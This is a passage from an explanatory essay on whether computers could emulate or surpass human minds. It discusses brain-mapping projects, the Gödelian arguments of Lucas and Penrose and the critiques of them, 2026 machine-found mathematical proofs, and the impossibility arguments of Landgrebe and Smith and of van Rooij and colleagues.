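But Kelly's conclusion does not follow. An artificial platform can run at a different speed from a biological one without being slower, and designers can often make up for slow parts by running more of them at once. His argument about cost concerns artificial brain tissue. He says that the closer such tissue came to the real thing, the cheaper it would be to simply make a human, which takes nine months. That may well be true of tissue, but it doesn't apply to silicon, where a second copy of a program costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. Kelly may also be right that silicon minds would think differently from people, which he considers their chief asset. This is compatible with the class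 claim, which compares only how well systems perform.

### Worms, flies and mice

Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of an LLM trained on someone's diary to distinguish emulation from imitation. The LLM might copy the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would have to contain the memory, or lack it, for the same reasons as the original brain.

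Building a brain simulation takes three kinds of work. Researchers record the activity of neurons in living animals. They then preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. AI traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome. Finally, researchers build a model of the mapped neurons and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings.

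The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. More than three decades later, Carlsmith found that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who worked on a project to simulate the worm, told him that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. By 2025, some models with simulated bodies reproduced specific behaviours, but none reproduced the whole worm.

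In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026, the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners released a map of a male's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

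Simulated fly brains reproduce some real circuits well. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole female fly brain from little more than its connections and the likely chemical messenger of each neuron. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that real flies use to begin feeding. The team then activated some of the predicted neurons in living flies, and this produced the expected movements. This is good evidence that wiring alone determines a fair amount of what a brain does, at least in simple reflexes.

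A simulated fly brain is a long way from a complete fly. After the male fly map came out, people posted videos of simulated fly brains playing *Doom*, trading cryptocurrency and slicing blocks in the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The *Beat Saber* player had overlearned a single track, made little use of visual input, and could not play other tracks.

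Researchers have mapped only part of the mouse visual cortex, which the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes as something people had long thought impossible. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost 200 to 300 million dollars and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Correcting the tracings by hand would cost another 7 to 21 billion dollars.

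The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate it at about 16,500 dollars per neuron for the original worm and about 100 dollars in recent work on young zebrafish. Mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost 8.6 trillion dollars at 100 dollars each, or 86 billion dollars at the one dollar each that *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects for around 2030.

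Researchers have also used large computer clusters to run simulations that approach the human brain in size. These show that computers can handle the scale, but they are not emulations of anyone's brain, because they use very simplified neurons and do not follow the wiring of any actual person.

### What is missing from a wiring map

A wiring map made from electron microscope images shows which neurons connect, but not which receptors sit at each synapse or which ion channels each neuron has. These molecules help determine how strongly a signal acts and how easily a neuron fires. Models also usually omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Brains rewire themselves as they learn, and a map of one moment does not contain the rules for how the connections change.

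Recordings of living brains could fill some of these gaps, but no technique yet records every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Even with good recordings, many different settings of a model can fit the data equally well. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want more experiments that switch particular neurons on or off to see what changes. For now, a shortage of data limits emulation more than computing power does. A single graphics processor can already simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's.

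A 2017 experiment that Carlsmith describes helps to explain why simulating a brain depends so much on data about its parts. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple computer chip from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, yet the methods did not reveal how the chip organises its processing. The simulation still ran perfectly well, because engineers know exactly what a transistor does. Although brains are far more complicated, emulating one would not require a theory of thought either, as long as researchers knew well enough what each neuron and synapse does. At present they do not, and the philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that nobody could ever obtain an adequate model of such a complex system.

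### Whether emulation is well defined

Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) argue in *Are people smarter than machines?* that even if somebody switched on an emulated brain, nobody could establish that the emulation had succeeded, because the idea of emulating human abilities is not well defined. Part of their argument is that physical computers only approximate Turing machines, since they have limited memory and may make mistakes, and that nobody can formally prove the Church–Turing thesis. They also think that people may have intuitive abilities that cannot be formally described, in which case there would be nothing precise to compare a machine with.

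They add a short proof about testing. An examiner wants to know whether a sealed box that answers yes or no to any question is always right. The examiner asks finitely many questions, gets the right answer each time, and passes the box. Another box could give the same answers to those questions but a wrong answer to one the examiner never asked, and the examiner would mistakenly pass it too. So no finite test can establish for certain what a box will do in future.

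The proof is valid, but it applies equally to people. No finite exam can prove that a student knows how to multiply, yet teachers have good reason to think that some students do. Maguire and colleagues accept that a well-designed test can justify great confidence. Besides testing an emulation's behavior, its makers can inspect its parts and compare them with the brain they copied. Two systems can also behave alike even if no one can prove that they do.

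Part of the disagreement is over words. Maguire and colleagues use "emulate" to mean matching or exceeding human capacity, without limit or mistakes. Chalmers asks only for an approximate match in behaviour, a standard that humans could meet from one day to the next.

Still, their complaint fits the current state of the science. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers have no standard criteria for judging an emulation and do not know which biological details a faithful one needs. There is therefore no agreed standard for when an emulation is close enough, even for a worm. Maguire and colleagues suggest asking how well machines can simulate particular abilities. That is enough for the class claim, but a claim to have emulated a whole person would need a stricter test.

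The slow progress with worms is only weak evidence that emulation is impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and biologists know how to describe the missing measurements, even those they cannot yet make. The physical case that emulation is possible in principle is fairly strong. There is no sign so far that thinking depends on unlimited precision or on physics that a computer cannot approximate. The case depends on that lack of evidence, so a discovery in neuroscience could still overturn it.

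A permanent failure to emulate the brain would be little evidence against other kinds of machine intelligence. If researchers could never measure a living brain in enough detail, they could not copy it, but chess programs beat grandmasters without copying their brains. If the brain turned out to use some process that no Turing machine can carry out, a computer might still do the same tasks by different means, unless the tasks themselves required that process. Emulation matters to the argument because it would guarantee that at least one program has the full range of human abilities. Other approaches lack that guarantee, but they do not require a complete map of the brain.

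## Whether Gödel's theorem shows that minds exceed machines

If people can do something that no computer could do even in principle, no computer can fully emulate a brain, however much biologists learn about neurons. The best-known attempt to identify such an ability starts from a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof, stated precisely enough that a computer could check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic fails to prove some true sentence of arithmetic.

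Gödel's proof turns sentences into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 2. The sentence 0 = 0 then gets the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the sentence. Proofs are sequences of sentences, so they get numbers too. Calculation can check whether one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another, so a system that can do arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs.

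Some formulas have a blank for a number, such as "__ is even". Gödel's construction gives every formula a number and uses this formula: "Filling the blank in formula number __ with that formula's own number gives a sentence that has no proof." Call this formula's number d, and let G be the sentence made by filling its blank with d. G is about the sentence made by filling the blank in formula d with d, which is G itself, so G is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.

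If the system proved G, G would be false. The system could also confirm by calculation that a proof of G exists, which would amount to proving G's negation, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which means G is true. Adding G as a new axiom only produces a larger system with its own unprovable sentence.

This reasoning shows that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can prove that conditional too. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent system cannot do. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. The logician Feferman explains in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument* that ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove that G and the statement of consistency are equivalent.

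### Turing's version and his reply

Turing (1950) called the argument from Gödel's theorem the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines and stated it using his own result. Someone gives a machine a description of another machine and asks whether that other machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. If the described machine is related in a certain simple way to the one answering, the answer will be wrong or will never come. A person who follows the proof knows this, and so seems to have an ability the machine lacks.

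Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. He added that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has outdone only that machine, since another machine might answer it correctly.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned the objection into an argument that no machine is an adequate model of the mind:

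1. A machine follows a finite set of definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. So for every such machine, there is a truth that a mind can see and the machine cannot produce.
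5. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Lucas thought Turing's point about other machines was irrelevant, because a model of the mind has to be one particular machine. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist names a machine and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may switch to a better machine, but that one has a Gödel sentence too.

He also conceded that people could build a machine to simulate "any desired piece of mind-like behaviour", and even to outdo people at it, but he held that no machine could simulate every piece. This is close to accepting the class claim and rejecting the single-machine claim. But if recognising the truth of Gödel sentences in general counts as one capacity, his argument would also threaten the class claim, since no machine would have that capacity in full.

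The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that the machine can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent. Someone with a full description of the system can write down G mechanically, but knowing whether G is true can be as hard as any problem in mathematics.

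The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is equivalent to the claim that a certain calculation comes out right for every whole number. Suppose someone adds that claim to ordinary arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis is true, all the axioms of the new system are true, so it is consistent. If the hypothesis is false, the calculation fails for some number, arithmetic can prove this, and the new system contradicts itself. The system's Gödel sentence is therefore true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. A logician in 1961 could have written that sentence down, but nobody then could tell whether it was true.

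Lucas acknowledged that at best we can say the machine is consistent "provided we are". If a machine is supposed to model a person's mind, that person can say the machine is consistent only if he can say the same of himself. Lucas's argument therefore requires that human reasoning be consistent and that people know it is.

Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, so Lucas's argument would not apply. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He added that thought is possible only if we assume our own consistency.

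That people have to assume their own consistency is a fair reply to the idea that they are inconsistent, but having to assume something is different from knowing it. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory had seemed like common sense but turned out to contain a contradiction. If informal confidence is enough for people, a program could have it too, by assigning a high probability to its own consistency without proving it.

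People also have blind spots like the machine's. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave an example in 1962, which was roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, and a machine could print it, but Lucas could not assert it without contradicting himself. Few people would conclude from this that his mind was inferior to everyone else's.

### Penrose's version

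In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose begins with a more cautious conclusion, that mathematicians do not find truths with an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion but does not see it as a threat to AI, because people might be running a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

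Penrose finds this implausible. He argues that a system that captured human mathematics would consist of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians could recognise each of them as valid. Chalmers replies that a simulated brain would instead be a huge program that took in a statement, ran for a while and gave a verdict. Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the program itself, and nobody could check them by inspection.

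Penrose's book also contains a newer argument, which Chalmers thought most commentators had missed. It avoids the need to inspect the system:

1. Suppose that a system F captures every method of proof that people could ever use. For short, "I am F".
2. I trust those methods, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F".
3. So on this supposition the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
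4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I have just established it from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should be able to prove whatever I can establish that way.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

The premise about human consistency is now in step 2, where the mathematician is certain that human methods of proof are sound. Chalmers, drawing on discussions with Daryl McCullough, argues that this certainty alone causes the contradiction. His argument applies to any reasoner, human or machine, who is completely certain of being consistent, and uses the sentence G, defined as "I do not believe G". The reasoner can work out that believing G would lead to a contradiction, so a consistent reasoner does not believe G. Being certain of consistency, the reasoner concludes "I do not believe G". This conclusion is G itself,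 so the reasoner now believes G and reaches the contradiction.

This derivation does not assume that the reasoner is a computer, so Chalmers concludes that Penrose blames the wrong assumption. People may well be sound, but they cannot know it with complete certainty.

Penrose (1996) answered that a reasoner can safely have this certainty if it is restricted to sentences stating that a particular Turing machine never stops. Chalmers's sentence about belief is outside that class. Penrose imagines an oracle that judges every sentence in the class correctly and knows that it does, and no contradiction follows. This shows that some forms of self-trust are harmless. But his own argument may not stay within the restriction, since "I am F" is a statement about everything people could ever prove.

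In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* makes the first option precise as the claim that the mathematical output of an idealised human mind would differ from that of every idealised machine.

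In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) examines Penrose's newer argument in a formal system that can express the notions of truth and provability the argument needs. In this system, Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable, but neither of its two options can be proved or refuted, and Penrose's argument is invalid. In *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, Johannes Stern finds that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but only because of a feature he considers pathological.

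A person can reject the argument without believing that minds are computers. Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did not strengthen that view. He corrected several of Penrose's statements about Gödel's theorems and thought that the corrections made the case neither better nor worse. He doubted the computational model because of how mathematicians work. He pictured a purely mechanical mathematician as generating every possible proof in turn until one ended with the desired statement, whereas people use heuristics, insight and inspiration.

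### Quantum processes in microtubules

Penrose infers that the brain does something no Turing machine can do. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough to explain this, because Deutsch's universal quantum computer can compute only those functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can. Penrose therefore appeals to physics that nobody has worked out yet.

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, and physicists disagree about how this becomes the single result they observe. Penrose proposes that gravity makes the superposition collapse after a time of roughly ħ/E, where E measures the gravitational difference between the states. He thinks the outcome may not be computable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the collapse occurs in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Their model requires superpositions to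 last for tens of milliseconds and then influence how neurons fire.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long such superpositions could survive in a warm brain. Surrounding ions and water molecules constantly disturb a superposition and destroy its distinctive quantum behaviour, a process called decoherence. Tegmark calculated that decoherence would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule and about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron that was both firing and not firing. He took the timescale of thought to be between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, so even the microtubule would lose its superposition at least ten billion times too quickly.

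Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. With their corrections, his formula gave the superpositions a lifetime of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That was still at least a hundred times too short, but they suggested that ordered water and a gel of protein around the microtubules could protect the superpositions for 10 to 100 milliseconds. In 2009 Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues argued that tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, lacks properties the model requires, and that no known physical mechanism could make the model work.

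Supporters have pointed to newer experiments. In 2024 a team at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and found that the rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. That year Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported signs of a collective quantum effect in how microtubules emit ultraviolet light at room temperature. Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, argued in 2025 that the experimental evidence supports a quantum account of consciousness. But physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported in 2020 that they had found no sign of the radiation that the simplest theory of gravitational collapse predicts.

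The rat experiment suggests that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but they could matter for ordinary chemical reasons. The optical effect is far briefer than a thought. Neither result is evidence that microtubules do anything a Turing machine cannot compute, which is the part of the proposal that would prevent a computer from simulating a brain. As Chalmers notes, someone unconvinced by the argument from Gödel has little other reason to think that physics is non-computable.

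Even if Penrose were right about the brain, Chalmers's reply that engineers might use the same physics would still apply, since brains grow from ordinary matter. Lucas also allowed that a sufficiently complex artefact might answer Gödel's question correctly, but said that it would then no longer be a machine in his sense, and that its makers would have created a mind. Whether the artefact is called a machine or a mind does not affect whether people could build something that surpasses them.

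### Mathematics by machine in 2026

For decades, until 2026, experience seemed to favour Lucas and Penrose, because computers could calculate but rarely proved anything mathematicians cared about without a person supplying the ideas.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27 per cent. For 42 per cent there was a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

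Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, which a program might find by searching through cases, and most of the others were general proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

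The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people had ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct and proved the right statement.

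This was joint work by a person and a program. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of attempts, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a program can do alone.

The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls frontier AI systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. In the few months before the post appeared in December, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of such problems. A few years earlier, people were mocking these systems for failing to multiply numbers reliably.

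Machines now surpass people at finding proofs for many kinds of open problem, but not yet at every part of mathematics, which also includes choosing worthwhile questions and explaining the answers. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians accepted it before anyone understood it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thinks that once people understand the ideas in the October papers, they will be able to use them for all sorts of new things, unless they leave that to AI as well.

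These results weaken one reason to believe Penrose. He asked how mathematicians, if they were only computational, could come so close to an ideal of understanding that lies beyond computation. Every step an LLM takes is an ordinary computation, and LLMs now produce proofs that experts find creative. They do not work through all possible proofs in order, as Feferman's mechanical mathematician would. So whatever insight is, finding deep proofs does not seem to require non-computable physics.

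Lucas claimed that each machine cannot prove some truth that a mind can see. He never denied that a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and no finite list of such achievements could refute his claim. The roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve don't support it either, because people had not solved them.

The new proof does settle the example given earlier. Arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true. People learned this with a machine's help, after human insight alone had failed to settle the hypothesis for more than 150 years.

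Checking the proof also made consistency a practical problem. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became good at finding bugs in the programs that check Lean proofs in 2026, so he wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. The Lean and Mathlib communities describe that guarantee as "relative to set theory". Gödel's second theorem implies that set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Mathematicians trust set theory anyway, partly because they have found no contradiction in the standard axioms in a century of use. A program could weigh the same evidence.

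## Whether the right program could be found

Even if logic and physics allow a program with every human capacity, people still have to find one. This is the third step of the case for "yes", and it is hard because there are so many possible programs. A string of 1,000 bits is about as long as a short text message, yet there are roughly 10³⁰¹ such strings. A computer that had tested a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁹. The weights of a leading LLM take up billions of times as much space as one of these strings, so nobody could find them by trying every possibility. A search can succeed only if it gets evidence along the way about which changes are improvements.

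In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. The approximation can be as close as one likes if the layer is large enough. This shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not show that a training program will find them from a limited number of examples.

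In 2010 Chalmers thought that the biggest obstacle to AI, ahead of computer speed, was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody was close to finding them. He doubted that programmers would ever write them by hand, but he did not rule out machine learning, artificial evolution or copying a brain. Machine learning has since found programs that prove famous conjectures. Some critics still think that no search will ever find a program with the full range of human abilities.

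### Systems that resist mathematical models

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of a book they published in 2022 and revised in 2025. They hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with intelligence as general as a person's, is impossible. They are strict materialists, so they do not appeal to a soul, and they do not think that computers are too slow. Their argument is about models:

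1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of that system.
2. People can obtain adequate models only of what Landgrebe and Smith call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture.
3. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system is never in equilibrium, its behaviour depends on context, and even its range of possible states keeps changing.
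4. So nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, and no program will reproduce it.

The formal part of the argument uses the concept of ergodicity. The concept applies to a system that changes by a fixed rule, where the probability of finding the system in any given set of states stays the same over time. A set of states is closed off if the system never enters or leaves it. The system is ergodic if every closed-off set has a probability of either 0 or 1. This means that its states do not divide into separate regions, each with some chance of confining the system permanently.

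In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved what follows from this. If X is some measurable quantity, then in an ergodic system

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average of X over one very long history, and the right side is its average over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities. Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do a million people who each roll it once. Now suppose half of a population receives coins with two heads, the other half receives coins with two tails, and everyone tosses their own coin for life. This process is not ergodic, because half of all tosses come up heads but each person sees only heads or only tails.

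Landgrebe and Smith borrow a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, which looks like growth of 5 per cent a round. But a gambler who wins once and loses once has multiplied his money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a decline of about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

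Both figures are correct. Starting from $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but three in four gamblers have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, but a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky people hold nearly all the money, so the average over all gamblers is a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them.

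To get from gambling to machine learning, Landgrebe and Smith look at what training measures. A training program reduces the average penalty on n examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the network's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. Developers actually care about the expected penalty on cases the network will meet later. A low penalty in training is good evidence of a low penalty later if both sets of cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing cases from outside any distribution that anyone has sampled. Good results in training would then guarantee nothing about the future.

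This last step is weaker than it looks, because a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. Dividing one gambler's wealth after each round by the figure for the round before soon shows that it is always multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, about equally often. That is enough to work out both the 5 per cent growth and the 5 per cent decline. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simple, but they deny that real complex systems have any such underlying regularity. Their argument then depends on this denial, which the mathematics of ergodicity does not establish. Nor does the lack of a guarantee mean that a system will fail, since a doctor who trained on last year's patients can still treat next year's successfully without one.

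They also answer the physicalist argument that the brain is a finite physical system, so by the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle a universal computer can simulate it. They reply that the principle is a conjecture that modern physics does not support. Even if it is true, they add, it helps only someone who already has the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not help anyone forecast an open environment.

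The point about the starting state has some merit, since biologists cannot yet take all the measurements they would need even for a worm. But it depends on the assumption that a simulation must follow individual particles, which is doubtful because neurons are noisy. As for forecasting, a simulated brain would not need a predictive model of everything that might happen to it. People have no such model. Their brains respond to what does happen, and a simulated brain with a camera and a microphone could do the same.

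### Whether a machine has to model the brain

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He thinks the book conflates the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems adequately with the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim for their argument, but most of their evidence consists of research projects that failed with the methods available at the time.

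Computer scientists have proved that some programs are impossible. Turing, for example, showed that assuming a program could tell whether any given program will eventually stop leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution in mathematics that would be needed, but Rapaport replies that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

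He also rejects the premise that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the brain. Two programs can sort the same list by entirely different steps, and either will do for someone who just needs the result. Similarly, a hot-air balloon pilot needs to know how warm air behaves in bulk, and a description of every atom would get in the way. Rapaport compares the book's argument to saying that people could reach the moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

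Much of the disagreement is about how good a model has to be. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport points out that human drivers are nowhere near that standard, and that the important question is whether serious accidents become less frequent, not whether they stop entirely. People also act on incomplete models of the world. A complete model would contain too much detail for anyone to act on in time.

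Rapaport was defending machines that match people, but the reasoning also applies to machines that surpass them. To be better than a person at driving or conversation, a machine needs to make fewer or less serious mistakes. It can do that with a model that is still wrong in many places.

Landgrebe and Smith think people have an advantage here. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and this is what they mean by intelligence. But every brain has had a great deal of preparation, through hundreds of millions of years of natural selection and, in adults, decades of experience. All of this came from the past, as an LLM's training text does. If people can still cope with new situations, then a physical system formed under old conditions can sometimes handle new ones.

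As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith cannot credit this to anything non-physical. They must argue that people could never build another such system because nobody could first obtain an adequate model. But engineers often build things they cannot model completely. Rapaport notes that the book's examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers.

Their more specific forecasts have not done well. The book argued that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. In 2023 Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, though he thought it did not understand what it was saying. The 2026 paper predicts that machines will not cope with token sequences absent from their training material. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of the same year, which nobody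 had written before.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that they would expect computers to succeed at mathematics because it has fixed rules. A fairer test of their thesis would be an unfamiliar social situation with no agreed rules. A computer's success there would count heavily against them, but failure would be harder to interpret, since it could also mean that developers had not yet found a good enough method.

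### A proof that learning takes too long

A program can also be impossible to find in practice because any search for it would take too long. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues this while assuming that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists.

They rely on the standard distinction in computer science between tractable and intractable problems. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, n, and intractable otherwise. For an input of size 100, a computer running a billion steps per second would finish n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but 2ⁿ steps would take it about 40 trillion years.

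Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a humanlike AI. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. A string of n bits describes the situation, and another string describes the behaviour. For every situation s there is a set B_s of humanlike behaviours, which is part of the set B of all possible behaviours. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

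Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are humanlike, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program must beat that rate by ε(n). This margin can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than one over some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's method does not have to produce such a program every time, only with a probability that meets the same low standard.

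The other conditions also make the task easier. The data contain no errors or bias, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues simplify the task deliberately, because if even this version is intractable, the messier task facing real engineers should be at least as hard.

Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem each example pairs a string of n bits with a single further bit, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some short, fast program predicts the further bit every time, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, given assumptions that most of his colleagues believe but nobody has proved. The rest of the argument is a proof by contradiction:

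1. Suppose that some fast method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to M, with the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect predictor must exist. If it does not, there is very probably no such predictor.
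5. M therefore provides a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since no fast way exists, M does not exist either.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems decoys, which seem humanlike only until someone tests them rigorously. They also don't think engineers could build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way of making and assembling the pieces would be a fast way of making the whole.

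### What the proof assumes about the data

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the proof goes wrong at the second step. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he explains that M was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a fast program can sample, and need not resemble anything a person would do. M might work very well on human behaviour and fail on these examples.

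One could avoid the problem by defining AI-by-Learning as the task of learning from any such distribution. The proof would then be valid, but it would show only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have broadly known since the 1980s.

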